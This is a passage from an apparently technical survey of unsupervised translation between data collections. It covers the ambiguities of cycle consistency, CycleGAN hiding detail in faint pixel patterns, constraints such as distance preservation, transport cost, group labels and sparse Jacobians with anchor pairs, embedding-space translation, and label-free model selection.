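| StyleGAN2 | 0.425 | 0.637 | 0.575 | 0.780 |
| StyleGAN2 with pairing loss | 0.423 | 0.731 | 0.578 | 0.784 |
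| StyleGAN2 with mode-seeking term | 0.276 | 0.460 | 0.521 | 0.520 |

Without augmentation, the pairing loss improved coverage but left recall unchanged, which fits the idea that it adds variety within regions the generator already reaches. With augmentation, the loss made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues argue that augmentation hides the underlying problem without removing it, but augmentation may be enough for someone who only needs varied pictures.

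The mode-seeking term reduced both measures, which it was meant to increase. Mao and colleagues had found a small benefit on the same dataset with an older network, so the result may depend on the network or on the term's weight.

Without augmentation, raising the pairing loss's weight from 0.05 to 0.10 increased coverage only from 0.731 to 0.736, while precision fell from 0.677 to 0.650. The loss is most useful for a noise-fed generator that already reaches every mode but produces repetitive samples within each, particularly on data that are hard to augment.

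## Tying each output to its input

The pairing loss trains an extra network to recover the noise that produced each generated picture. Cycle consistency applies a similar idea to real inputs, and is the weakest of several constraints on the mapping. Stronger constraints can favour one mapping over another with the same output distribution, but each assumes something about the intended mapping. If that assumption is false, the constraint can select the wrong mapping.

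### What cycle consistency rules out

Let $G$ translate inputs $x$ into outputs, and let $F$ translate outputs $y$ back into inputs. The cycle loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \underset{y}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

Zhu and colleagues combined this loss with the adversarial one in CycleGAN. To show what this loss adds, the table gives its first term for each generator in the toy language with two sounds and two phonemes. Sounds are one-hot vectors, and each generator is paired with the best possible backward generator.

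| Generator | Cycle loss | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intended mapping | 0 | 100% |
| Swapped | 0 | 0% |
| Ignores the input, flips a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always /p/ | 1 | 50% |

The last two generators lose all information about the sound, so a backward generator can only guess it. The swapped generator keeps that information, because swapping again recovers every original sound.

The same happens with continuous data. For the two weather stations, the wrong formula $104 - 1.8x$ has the inverse $(104 - y)/1.8$, so the cycle loss is zero for every reading. In two or more dimensions, de Bézenac and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many such pairs of a wrong map and its inverse. Their proof rotates a Gaussian cloud, the same method that produced smooth reshufflings of images.

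Cycle consistency can also penalise the intended mapping. *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (Benaim and Wolf, 2017) gives the example of turning a zebra into a horse, which removes the stripes, so no backward generator can be expected to restore exactly the same ones. Mapping speech to a transcript has the same problem, since the transcript doesn't record the speaker's voice.

### Hidden information

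A network can meet the requirement to reconstruct its input by storing the missing details in its output in a form that neither the discriminator nor a person detects. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they translated a new photograph into a map and back, the reconstruction included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that area looked plain grey in the map. Raising the map's local contrast revealed faint texture in areas that had looked empty.

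They then added noise to the maps before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine detail rather than in the visible map.

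Such detail can hold enough information to encode a photograph. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. Changing each by −1, 0 or +1 level could in principle store about 39 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the photographs containing more information than the maps. Many photographs, with different roof colours and tree positions, correspond to the same map, so a one-to-one translation has to encode those differences in the map. They also found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to almost any map could make the backward generator produce a photograph of their choice. The necessary change shrank during training, which suggests that the two generators were learning together to write and read faint signals.

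A low cycle loss is therefore poor evidence that the visible content of an output follows its input. A simple test is to compress the outputs, or add slight noise to them, before translating them back. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, it depended on hidden detail. In speech recognition, soft outputs can also carry hidden information, because a backward generator can distinguish a probability of 0.90 from 0.91. Converting each output to a single symbol before translating back removes this information, but the designer then has to supply the speaker's voice separately or compare only features that don't depend on the voice.

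Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, but they did not test this. The channel would remove the need to hide anything, but the mapping would still be ambiguous, since a reshuffled mapping could use the channel just as well.

### Three ways to prefer one mapping

Designers can instead prefer mappings that preserve distances, are simple, or change the inputs as little as possible. These preferences can lead to different mappings even with only three data points. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 3, the outputs are 0, 2 and 3, and the intended mapping keeps them in order.

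| | Intended: 0→0, 1→2, 3→3 | Reversed: 0→3, 1→2, 3→0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the distance between two points | 0.67 | 0 |
| Simplest formula | Two straight pieces | $3 - x$ |
| Average squared movement | 0.33 | 6.33 |

Preserving distances and preferring simple formulas both select the reversed mapping. Minimising movement selects the intended one, but it would fail if the designer wanted the reversal, for example to convert minutes elapsed into minutes remaining.

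**Distances.** Benaim and Wolf assume that inputs which are far apart should have outputs that are far apart. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \underset{x,x'}{\text{mean}}\left|\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert_1-\mu_A}{\sigma_A} - \frac{\lVert G(x)-G(x')\rVert_1-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\right|$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within each collection. The loss needs no backward generator, and it penalises a generator that sends distinct inputs to the same output. A variant compares the left and right halves of a single image, so it works even with one image per batch.

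To support the assumption, Benaim and Wolf measured the correlation between distances before and after translation. It was 0.77 for horses turned into zebras and 0.73 for the reverse, but these figures come from CycleGAN's translations, which may differ from correct ones. Street photographs with known label maps provide better evidence. Their correlation was 0.65, which is high enough to be useful but means that the correct mapping has a loss well above zero.

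A wrong mapping can have a lower loss than the correct one, as in the three-point example. Flipping every brain scan left to right preserves all distances between scans, so this loss can't rule out that flip, which would move a tumour to the wrong side. Raw audio doesn't fit the assumption well either, because recordings of the same word by two speakers can be far apart while their transcripts are identical.

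*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) proposes that the intended mapping is the least complex one that aligns the two collections. The paper relates complexity to network depth and argues that the simplest such mapping is probably unique. It recommends using a network not much larger than the smallest one that works.

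A preference for simple mappings could explain why CycleGAN often succeeds, and it fits the better results of small generators in speech recognition. But the correct and reflected temperature formulas each need one multiplication and one addition, and a lookup table from sound to phoneme is no more complex with two entries swapped. de Bézenac and colleagues object that complexity alone can't express what a particular task requires. In their digit-swap experiment, two different intended mappings produced the same two collections, so any rule that depends only on the data must fail for one of them.

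**Transport cost.** de Bézenac and colleagues therefore make the preference explicit. The designer chooses a cost $c(x,y)$ that is low when $x$ and $y$ have the same meaning, and training solves

$$\min_G\; \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; c\bigl(x, G(x)\bigr) \quad\text{with } G(x) \text{ distributed like the real outputs}$$

If both distributions have densities and the cost is a strictly convex function of $x-y$, such as the squared distance, a standard theorem guarantees exactly one solution. Its inverse also minimizes the cost in the other direction, so in theory the cycle loss is unnecessary. However, that solution may not be the intended one.

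In the digit-swap experiment, the transport method with squared distance as its cost changed each digit and kept its position 99.9% of the time, as CycleGAN had. To make it keep the digit and change the position instead, the researchers trained a classifier to find which features encoded position and removed those features from the cost. The success rate on this second task rose from 0% to 83.4%. The classifier needed position labels, so the extra information came from supervision.

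In a separate toy task, increasing the scale of CycleGAN's initial weights from 0.01 to 1 made the network move points much further at the start of training, and it no longer found the correct pairing. Explicitly minimising the transport cost gave accurate results even with large initial weights. These results support the earlier suggestion that CycleGAN succeeds partly because of an accidental bias towards small changes, and they show that a routine setting can remove that bias.

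### Translating between embedding spaces

Preserving distances is a more plausible goal when both collections are embeddings of similar material. Two language models may give the same texts different coordinates but still place mostly the same texts close together. A rotation could then map one set of embeddings onto the other.

MUSE (Conneau et al., 2018) used this idea to translate words without a dictionary. It trains a linear map from one language's word embeddings to another's and keeps the map nearly orthogonal. An orthogonal map can rotate and reflect the space but can't stretch it. According to Schnaus and colleagues, the discriminator in this family of methods is trained to distinguish mapped embeddings from real embeddings in the other language.

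The restriction to orthogonal maps rules out most reshufflings, but not those that are themselves rotations or reflections. If the embeddings formed a Gaussian cloud with a different width along each of 768 axes, flipping any set of axes would preserve the cloud, so $2^{768}$ orthogonal maps would fit equally well. Only asymmetries in the embeddings, such as clusters of different sizes at irregular distances, can narrow these to a single map.

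A rotation also fails when word similarities differ between the two spaces. English "bank" is related to both money and rivers, while French has "banque" for one and "rive" for the other, and no orthogonal map can put one English point on two French ones. More generally, if two words have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in one language and their translations have 0.5 in the other, no orthogonal map can place both words exactly on their translations.

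Whether separately trained networks agree up to a rotation depends on how they were trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves this agreement for networks that learn by predicting one view of an input from another, with a term that prevents collapse. The result holds when the paired views in both kinds of data, such as two observations of one scene, relate the same underlying states of the world. If the views are only corrupted copies of a single observation, the network learns a representation specific to that type of data. The theorem supports using a rotation in the first case, but it doesn't show that the rotation can be found without examples paired across the two kinds of data.

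**How vec2vec works.** Jha and colleagues tackled embeddings of whole passages with vec2vec. An adapter for each embedding model converts its vectors into a common latent space, a shared network processes them there, and another adapter converts the result into the target model's space. Discriminators compare distributions both in the latent space and at the output. Three more losses constrain the mapping:

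- Reconstruction requires a vector to survive the trip into the latent space and back to its own space.
- Cycle consistency requires it to survive a trip to the other model's space and back.
- Vector space preservation compares the dot products between translated vectors with the dot products between original ones.

The last loss uses an idea similar to Benaim and Wolf's. As printed, its formula compares two texts from one batch with two unrelated texts from the other, so it wouldn't be zero even for a perfect translation. Comparing the same two texts before and after translation would fit its stated purpose better.

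Jha and colleagues ranked 8,192 candidates by their similarity to each translated vector. The correct vector came first at least 82% of the time for every pair of text-only models in the main experiment. But when the two models shared the same underlying network, the correct vector came first 99% to 100% of the time even without translation, so only the pairs with different networks really test the method.

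To measure the contribution of each part, they removed components from the translator between two models called GTE and GTR.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank of correct vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| No vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| No latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
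| Neither preservation nor cycle loss | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |
| No hyperparameter tuning | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

A random ordering would give an average rank of about 4,096, so all the reduced versions were close to chance. Cosine similarity can be high even when matching is this poor. An optimal-transport baseline reached a cosine similarity of 0.70, close to vec2vec's 0.75, but almost never ranked the correct vector first. Ranking accuracy is therefore more informative, although it requires known pairs.

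The ablations alone don't establish that every loss is essential, because the method also depends heavily on its seed. In a test with 15 seeds for each of two pairs and a fixed training budget, 14 runs succeeded for related models and only 3 for unrelated ones, where success meant ranking the correct vector first at least 80% of the time. The paper's count of fully trained models suggests one run per ablation. If the full method succeeded in only 20% of runs, five single runs would all fail by chance about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because the seed test used a different pair and shorter training, but repeated runs would be needed to separate the effect of a missing loss from bad luck.

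Data from a new source also reduced accuracy. A translator from GTR to a model called E5 ranked the correct vector first for 84% of encyclopedia passages and questions but only 1% of medical records. The GTE translator's accuracy fell from 92% with a million GTE embeddings for training to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Dar (2025) calls the adversarial method unstable and computationally demanding, and *mini-vec2vec* replaces it with an algorithm that fits a nearly orthogonal map without a discriminator. The algorithm groups each set of embeddings into clusters and measures the similarities between cluster centres within each set. It then looks for the matching of centres that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. The matched centres provide approximate pairs. The algorithm fits a map to these pairs, then refines it by repeatedly matching nearest neighbours. Dar repeats the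 clustering and matching several times because single attempts are often unreliable.

Dar reports that this method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy while running on a standard processor and training on 60,000 examples instead of 2 million. If so, the useful information is in the geometry of the embeddings, and adversarial training is only one way to extract it.

Images and text have less geometry in common. Schnaus and colleagues tested 21 combinations of image and text models and measured the share of candidates that ranked closer than the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and 0.154 for their refinement of it, while a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs scored 0.0006. The unpaired methods therefore find the right general subject more often than the right picture. Common measures of geometric similarity predicted which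 combinations would work, but computing them normally requires some pairs.

A few known pairs can help, but ten independent pairs fix a 768-dimensional orthogonal map in only ten directions, and the unpaired data must determine the rest. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tested this on a combination of image and text models that stayed at chance without pairs. The method of Schnaus and colleagues scored 0.023 with 1,000 pairs (lower is better). A version that pooled a collection of models scored 0.020 with no pairs and 0.015 with ten. Extra models can therefore replace many pairs, at least in this difficult case, but pairs still help.

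### Matching labelled groups separately

Labels can exclude reshufflings without giving any exact pairs. Suppose both weather stations note whether each reading comes from summer or winter. The readings average 23°C in summer and 17°C in winter, with a standard deviation of 4°C in each season and equal numbers of readings. The reflection $40 - x$ still preserves the distribution of the whole log, but it swaps the summer and winter distributions. The reflection $46 - x$ preserves the summer distribution and $34 - x$ preserves the winter one, but no single reflection preserves both.

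Shrestha and Fu turned this idea into a general method in 2024. For every label $u$, the same invertible generator must carry the inputs with that label onto the outputs with that label:

$$G(x) \text{ given } u \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; y \text{ given } u, \qquad \text{for every } u$$

In the adversarial version, each label has its own discriminator. The method identifies the intended mapping if the groups are sufficiently diverse, meaning that for any two separate regions $A$ and $B$ of the input space (open, connected and non-empty), at least one label gives them different probabilities.

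Suppose a wrong generator satisfies the criterion. Applying it and then undoing the intended mapping gives a single reshuffling $m$ that preserves the distribution of every group. Since $m$ moves at least one point, it maps some small region $A$ around that point to a separate region $m(A)$. The two regions then have equal probability under every label, which contradicts the condition. The two seasons satisfy the condition, so two labels are enough for the weather stations.

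Labels such as digit classes can fail to meet the theorem's condition. If the groups don't overlap, two small regions inside the group of 7s can have equal probability under the label 7 and zero probability under every other label. A generator could then still turn one handwritten 7 into a differently written 7, though not into a 3. Shrestha and Fu found that small violations of the condition do limited harm, and the digit labels in their earlier experiment greatly improved the match with the correct images. Many applications may mainly need the class to be preserved.

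Shrestha and Fu's 2025 version replaces the discriminators with flow matching, which in its standard form draws a straight path from each input to an output. With several groups, these paths can cross, and one velocity field can't point in two directions at the same position and time. It learns an average instead, so some points end up in the wrong group. Shrestha and Fu therefore learn separate curved paths for each group. Adding up the groups' losses still didn't work reliably, because the paths could change to lower the loss without carrying the points to the right places. They solved this by requiring each group's velocity field to fit its own paths and then making the fields agree.

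The main practical drawback is that every example in both collections needs a label that keeps its meaning across the translation. For speech, labelling recordings and texts by topic might work, but labelling recordings by speaker wouldn't help unless the texts had matching speaker labels.

### When one known pair is enough

Shrestha and colleagues proved in 2026 that a single anchor pair, a known input and its correct output, can replace all these labels if the Jacobian of the intended mapping has a sparse structure. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A zero entry means that the output coordinate doesn't depend on that input coordinate.

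The theorem has three main assumptions in addition to a smooth, invertible mapping between continuous distributions:

- For every input coordinate, there is a set of output coordinates that have only that input in common.
- At least one exact pair is available, with its input drawn at random from the data.
- The Jacobian varies enough between inputs to rule out certain degenerate cases.

A mapping with three coordinates satisfies the sparsity assumption if, for example, output 1 depends on inputs 1 and 2, output 2 on inputs 2 and 3, and output 3 on inputs 3 and 1. The assumption holds because outputs 1 and 2 share only input 2, outputs 2 and 3 share only input 3, and outputs 1 and 3 share only input 1. It fails if every output depends on every input.

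The method searches for an invertible generator that matches the target distribution, maps the anchor correctly, and has as few nonzero Jacobian entries as possible. The proof rules out the alternatives in three steps.

1. Sparsity leaves only simple errors. An earlier theorem on separating mixed signals implies that any solution equals the intended mapping after two changes to the input, which are reordering its coordinates and transforming each coordinate separately.
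2. Distribution matching leaves a finite number of these errors. Each transformation must carry the distribution of one coordinate onto that of another, and in one dimension only two smooth, invertible maps can do so, one increasing and one decreasing. With $D$ coordinates there are $D!$ orderings and at most $2^D$ choices of direction for each.
3. The anchor excludes the rest. An error can survive only if it leaves the anchor's input exactly where it is. A reversed coordinate leaves only its median in place, and a reordering requires an exact relation between coordinates. A randomly drawn input has either property with probability zero.

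For example, if two independent coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first two steps leave $2! \times 2^2 = 8$ mappings, one for each symmetry of the unit square.

| Input of the anchor pair | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 8 |

An anchor at (0.49, 0.52) would be enough in theory, but all eight mappings would send it to nearly the same place, so a small error could make them indistinguishable. A designer who can choose the anchor should therefore pick an unusual, asymmetric example. The theorem covers only exact pairs and unlimited data, so it doesn't bound the noise an anchor can tolerate.

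**Making it trainable.** Computing a full Jacobian for an image takes too much computation. Shrestha and colleagues instead change a few random input coordinates slightly and measure how much the output changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \underset{x,z}{\text{mean}}\left\lVert\frac{G(x+\delta z)-G(x)}{\delta}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is a random vector with only $S$ nonzero entries, and $\delta$ is small. The estimate needs two passes through the generator per sample, whatever the image size. In the digit experiment, changing about 100 of the 1,024 pixels at once worked much better than changing one, because it gives a less noisy estimate. The generator's design also has to permit sparsity. Standard instance normalisation makes every pixel depend on every other, so the image experiments used a replacement.

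The full loss is the sum of this term, the adversarial loss, a squared error on the anchor, and a reconstruction loss that encourages invertibility. The table shows what the two new terms contributed on the digit-rotation task. The error is the average distance between the output and the correct image.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.50 |
| With sparsity only | 0.63 |
| With one anchor only | 0.65 |
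| With sparsity and one anchor | 0.20 |

Combining the two terms worked, but neither helped on its own. This fits the theory, because infinitely many mappings can pass through one known pair, and sparsity alone still permits reversals and reorderings. For comparison, CycleGAN's error was 0.60, and the earlier method with digit labels reached 0.35.

The choice of anchor may matter more than the headline error of 0.20 suggests. The error averaged 0.37 over five randomly chosen anchors, with a standard deviation of 0.09. These runs had 20,000 training steps instead of 50,000, which could explain much of the difference. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the method isn't strongly sensitive to the anchor, but five shortened runs are limited evidence for that.

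Harder images needed more pairs. The next task was to turn drawings of shoes into photographs rotated by 90 degrees, with each output scored by its perceptual distance from the correct photograph.

| Anchor pairs | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.320 |

With ten pairs, the method scored close to group matching (0.29), which used a shoe-type label for every image, and far better than CycleGAN (0.65). With one pair, it did slightly worse than two of the other comparison methods (0.38 and 0.39). Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more pairs to imperfect optimisation and to Jacobians that are only approximately sparse. They recommend up to ten pairs for images of this size.

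They also translated between two kinds of single-cell measurement. Scientists can rarely take both from the same cell because measuring destroys it. One anchor again helped only when combined with the sparsity term.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to speech recognition, where the outputs are discrete and many recordings have the same transcript. But a known pair can still remove a finite ambiguity if the remaining candidates disagree on that pair. In the three-symbol language without a fixed start, knowing that one sound is A excludes both rotations, because each rotation changes every symbol. In the language with only the sentences ABC and DBE, a discriminator with a window of three leaves two relabelings. Knowing the sound for A settles the mapping, but knowing the sound for B doesn't help, because both relabelings agree on B.

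### Choosing a constraint

The constraints below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column assumes that the generator matches the target distribution exactly and satisfies the constraint.

| Constraint | Assumption about the intended mapping | Data needed | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle consistency | It loses no information | Two unpaired collections | Every invertible reshuffling; outputs may also hide information |
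| Preserving distances | Similar inputs have similar outputs | Unpaired data and a meaningful distance | Flips, rotations and other changes that preserve distances |
| Simplest mapping | It is simpler than every wrong match | Unpaired data and a suitably small network | Equally simple mappings, such as relabelings of a lookup table |
| Least-cost transport | It has the lowest chosen cost | Unpaired data and a cost that suits the task | None for continuous data and a strictly convex cost, but the unique answer can be wrong |
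| Orthogonal map | The two embedding spaces have nearly the same geometry | Unpaired embeddings | Rotations and reflections that preserve the whole set of embeddings |
| Matching labelled groups | Labels keep their meaning, and the groups are sufficiently diverse | A group label for every example in both collections | None if the assumption holds; otherwise reshufflings within groups |
| Sparse Jacobian with an anchor | Each input coordinate affects the outputs in a distinctive, sparse pattern | Unpaired data and one exact pair, or up to ten in practice | None in theory; noisy pairs and approximate sparsity can leave errors |

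## Choosing and testing a model without labels

Constraints on the mapping reduce the number of wrong solutions, but a designer still has to choose among many trained models. Baevski and colleagues trained 40 versions of wav2vec-U for each language. They tried two weights for each of the gradient penalty, the smoothness penalty and the diversity loss, and ran each of the eight combinations with five seeds. Every run also produces a series of checkpoints, so the designer has to decide when to stop. With labelled recordings, the designer could pick the model with the lowest error rate.

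### Why the adversarial loss is a poor guide

A generator's adversarial loss depends on its discriminator, which differs between runs and changes during training, so losses from two seeds, or from two points in one run, are hard to compare. Even an ideal discriminator wouldn't solve the problem, as the swapped generator in the toy language showed.

In *Comparing Unsupervised Word Translation Methods Step by Step*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2019) evaluated linear maps along the straight line from a failed map, produced by adversarial training, to a much better one fitted to a dictionary. Translation accuracy rose as soon as they left the failed map, but the discriminator's loss didn't change until they were very close to the good one. Over most of that line, the loss therefore couldn't be used to choose the more accurate map.

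The discriminator's accuracy isn't much help in choosing a model. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017), which introduced MUSE, tested an earlier rule that selects a model when this accuracy drops sharply, and found that it didn't track translation quality.

### The wav2vec-U selection rule

Baevski and colleagues instead judge each model by its transcripts of unlabelled recordings. A language model trained on phoneme text measures how fluent the transcripts are. For a transcript of $M$ phonemes $p_1,\ldots,p_M$, the negative log-likelihood per phoneme is

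$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\log p_{\text{LM}}(p_t \mid p_1,\ldots,p_{t-1})$$

They average this over all recordings and leave out silence symbols. A low value means fluent text, but a generator that repeats a few common phrases would also get a low value. They therefore measure vocabulary usage $U$ as well, which is the share of the phoneme set that appears anywhere in the transcripts. The rule has three steps:

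1. Compute the adjusted score $\mathrm{NLL} - \log U$ for every model. The model with the lowest score becomes the anchor.
2. Discard every model that does not satisfy $\mathrm{NLL} < \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{anchor}} + \log(U/U_{\text{anchor}}) + \log 1.2$.
3. Among the rest, keep the model whose transcripts have the highest total log-probability, without dividing by their length.

Since $\log 1.2$ is about 0.18, the second step keeps the models whose adjusted score is less than 0.18 above the anchor's. Here is an example with three models.

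| Model | NLL | Symbols used | Adjusted score | Upper limit on NLL | Phonemes per recording | Total NLL per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 50% | 2.69 | 1.94 | – | – |
| B | 2.4 | 95% | 2.45 | 2.58 | 60 | 144 |
| C | 2.5 | 100% | 2.50 | 2.63 | 55 | 137.5 |

Model A has the most fluent transcripts but uses only half the symbols. Model B has the lowest adjusted score, so it is the anchor. Model A fails the filter because its value of 2.0 exceeds its limit of 1.94, while B and C pass. The last step selects C, whose transcripts are slightly less fluent per phoneme than B's but shorter.

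Preferring shorter transcripts penalises a model that splits one phoneme into several, but it also favours a model that leaves phonemes out. The rule alone cannot show which of these explains the difference between B and C. Comparing the number of phonemes per second with a typical value for the language would be a useful extra check.

On the TIMIT benchmark, selection with this rule gave phoneme error rates 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than selection with a labelled development set. The comparison covered the whole system, including checkpoints, loss weights and the settings of the later decoding and self-training stages. The increase is small relative to the system's error rates of about 11% to 18%. However, TIMIT is small and clean, and the increase could be larger where the text differs more from the speech.

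The rule can miss some failures because it doesn't compare each transcript with its recording. A generator that gave the same ordinary sentence for every recording would have full vocabulary usage and a low NLL if that sentence contained all the phonemes. Counting the distinct transcripts would expose this generator, but not one that assigned a realistic variety of sentences to the wrong recordings.

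Baevski and colleagues use another score to decide how strongly the language model should influence the final transcripts. They multiply the language model's entropy on the final transcript by the edit distance between that transcript and the generator's raw output. Too little influence leaves the text garbled, while too much moves it far from the generator's output. If the transcripts are more predictable than real text, they substitute the entropy of real text, so stock phrases don't improve the score further. The same comparison with real text could help in choosing a generator. If held-out text had an NLL of 2.3, model A's 2.0 would itself be a warning sign.

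### Estimating error from disagreement

*Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (Benaim, Galanti and Wolf, 2017) compares two mappings on the same inputs. If they are very different but match the target distribution equally well, at least one must be wrong, so a designer should trust neither.

Let $R[G,H]$ be the average distance between the outputs of $G$ and $H$ for the same input, and let $y$ be the intended mapping. Choose a type of network, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of such networks whose outputs nearly match the target distribution. Then for any mapping $G_1$,

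$$R[G_1,y] \;\le\; \sup_{G_2\in\mathcal{P}} R[G_1,G_2] \;+\; \inf_{G\in\mathcal{P}} R[G,y]$$

In the proof, $G^*$ is the member of $\mathcal{P}$ closest to the intended mapping $y$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $G_1$ to $y$ is at most the distance from $G_1$ to $G^*$ plus the distance from $G^*$ to $y$. The distance from $G_1$ to $G^*$ can't exceed the largest disagreement between $G_1$ and any member of $\mathcal{P}$.

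Nobody can measure the second term without labels, so Benaim and colleagues assume that it is small. Their assumption, which they call the Occam's razor property, is that even the simplest networks able to match the two distributions include one close to the intended mapping. To estimate the first term, they train a second network to minimise

$$\text{mismatch with the target distribution} \;-\; \lambda\,R[G_1,G_2]$$

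The second network is therefore trained to produce realistic outputs that differ as much as possible from those of $G_1$. The value of $\lambda$ is set as high as possible without pushing the mismatch above a fixed threshold.

In the weather station example, a network that can represent any straight-line formula can match the Fahrenheit distribution with either the correct conversion $1.8x+32$ or the reflected one $104-1.8x$. The two formulas disagree by 14.4°F on average, so each gets an estimated error of 14.4°F. The estimate correctly shows that the answer is ambiguous, but not which formula is right. If the network could represent only decreasing formulas, the assumption would be false. The reflected formula would have no rival, so its estimated error would be zero even though it is off by 14.4°F on average.

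Training can also fail to find the most different rival, which makes the estimate too low. A large disagreement is therefore more informative than a small one.

Benaim and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets with known pairs, which they used only to measure the true error. The table shows the correlation between several quantities and that error during the training of DiscoGAN, an image translation system that uses cycle consistency. A correlation of 1 means that the quantity and the error rise and fall together exactly. DiscoGAN has one adversarial loss and one cycle loss for each direction of translation.

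| Dataset | Disagreement | Adversarial losses | Cycle losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and outlines | 1.00 | −0.15, −0.28 | 0.76, 0.79 |
| Bags and outlines | 1.00 | −0.26, −0.57 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Street scenes and labels | 0.94 | −0.66, −0.69 | −0.26, 0.80 |
| Building fronts and labels | 0.85 | −0.46, 0.66 | 0.92, 0.66 |
| Aerial photographs and maps | 1.00 | −0.81, 0.58 | 0.20, −0.14 |

The adversarial losses often moved in the opposite direction to the error. Disagreement followed the error more closely than the losses did on every dataset except the building fronts, where one cycle loss was slightly better. Benaim and colleagues explain that this dataset is ambiguous and permits several simple mappings. With DistanceGAN, the distance-preserving system of Benaim and Wolf, the correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.48 on building fronts to 1.00 on maps.

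These correlations show that disagreement can rank checkpoints, but they don't show that it gives the right error rate. Disagreement is also useless in the first few epochs, before the generator's outputs roughly match the target distribution. The method also worked for choosing the number of layers, with correlations from 0.84 to at least 0.99, and for predicting the error on individual images, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.98. Predictions for individual images take a lot of computation because each image needs its own second network.

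*Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) extends the theory to tasks with several acceptable mappings. The bound then limits the distance to the nearest acceptable mapping, which may not be the one the designer intended.

In speech recognition, a version of the idea that takes less computation is to transcribe the same recordings with two models trained from different seeds and count the edits between their transcripts. By the triangle inequality, the two models' errors must add up to at least this number. If the transcripts differ by 40 edits per 100 phonemes in the correct transcript, at least one model has an error rate of 20% or more. This bound needs no assumption about simplicity, but agreement between the models proves little, since both may have learned the same wrong mapping.

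### The MUSE criterion

Word translation allows a more direct score because mapped source words and target words are points in the same space. Conneau and colleagues use the current map to translate the 10,000 most frequent source words, then average the cosine similarities between the mapped words and their translations. They use this average, where higher is better, to decide when to stop training and to choose settings, and they halve the learning rate whenever it falls.

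Simply taking the nearest target word as the translation works poorly, because some words, called hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore choose the translation with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(Wx,y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y)$$

Here $W$ is the map, $r_T(Wx)$ is the average similarity between the mapped word and its 10 nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average similarity between the target word and its 10 nearest mapped words. Suppose a mapped word has a similarity of 0.70 to a hub with $r_S = 0.65$, and 0.66 to another word with $r_S = 0.40$. If $r_T$ is 0.50, the hub scores 0.25 and the other word scores 0.42, so the other word becomes the translation.

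The criterion tracked translation accuracy better than the Wasserstein distance did. *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration* (2020) later used 25,000 words and measured similarity in both directions. It found that the two-directional measure was more closely linked to accuracy than the one-directional version.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the criterion can pick a good run when most runs fail. They trained 10 maps into English from each of six difficult languages, refined them, and selected one per language by average similarity. They counted a run as a failure if it translated fewer than 2% of the test words correctly.

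| Language | Failed runs out of 10 | Accuracy of the selected run |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 9 | 27.5% |
| Farsi | 3 | 40.9% |
| Finnish | 1 | 58.9% |
| Latvian | 9 | 33.2% |
| Turkish | 2 | 60.6% |
| Vietnamese | 9 | 51.3% |

The selected run matched the best of the ten for every language. This is good evidence that the criterion can separate working maps from failed ones, which is easier than ranking several working maps. The failure counts for Estonian, Latvian and Turkish are lower in the paper's main text than in its table.

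A high average similarity shows that each mapped word is close to some target word, but not that this target word is the right one. A wrong rotation that leaves the whole set of embeddings unchanged could score as well as the right rotation.

### Equally fluent outputs

No label-free score can distinguish two mappings whose outputs are equally fluent unless it adds an assumption about how outputs relate to inputs. For example, if a language has only the sentences ABC and DBE, the correct recogniser and one that swaps them have the same NLL, vocabulary usage and length, and each is the other's strongest rival in a disagreement test. Mode counts and the birthday test can't distinguish them either.

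### Ten labelled checks

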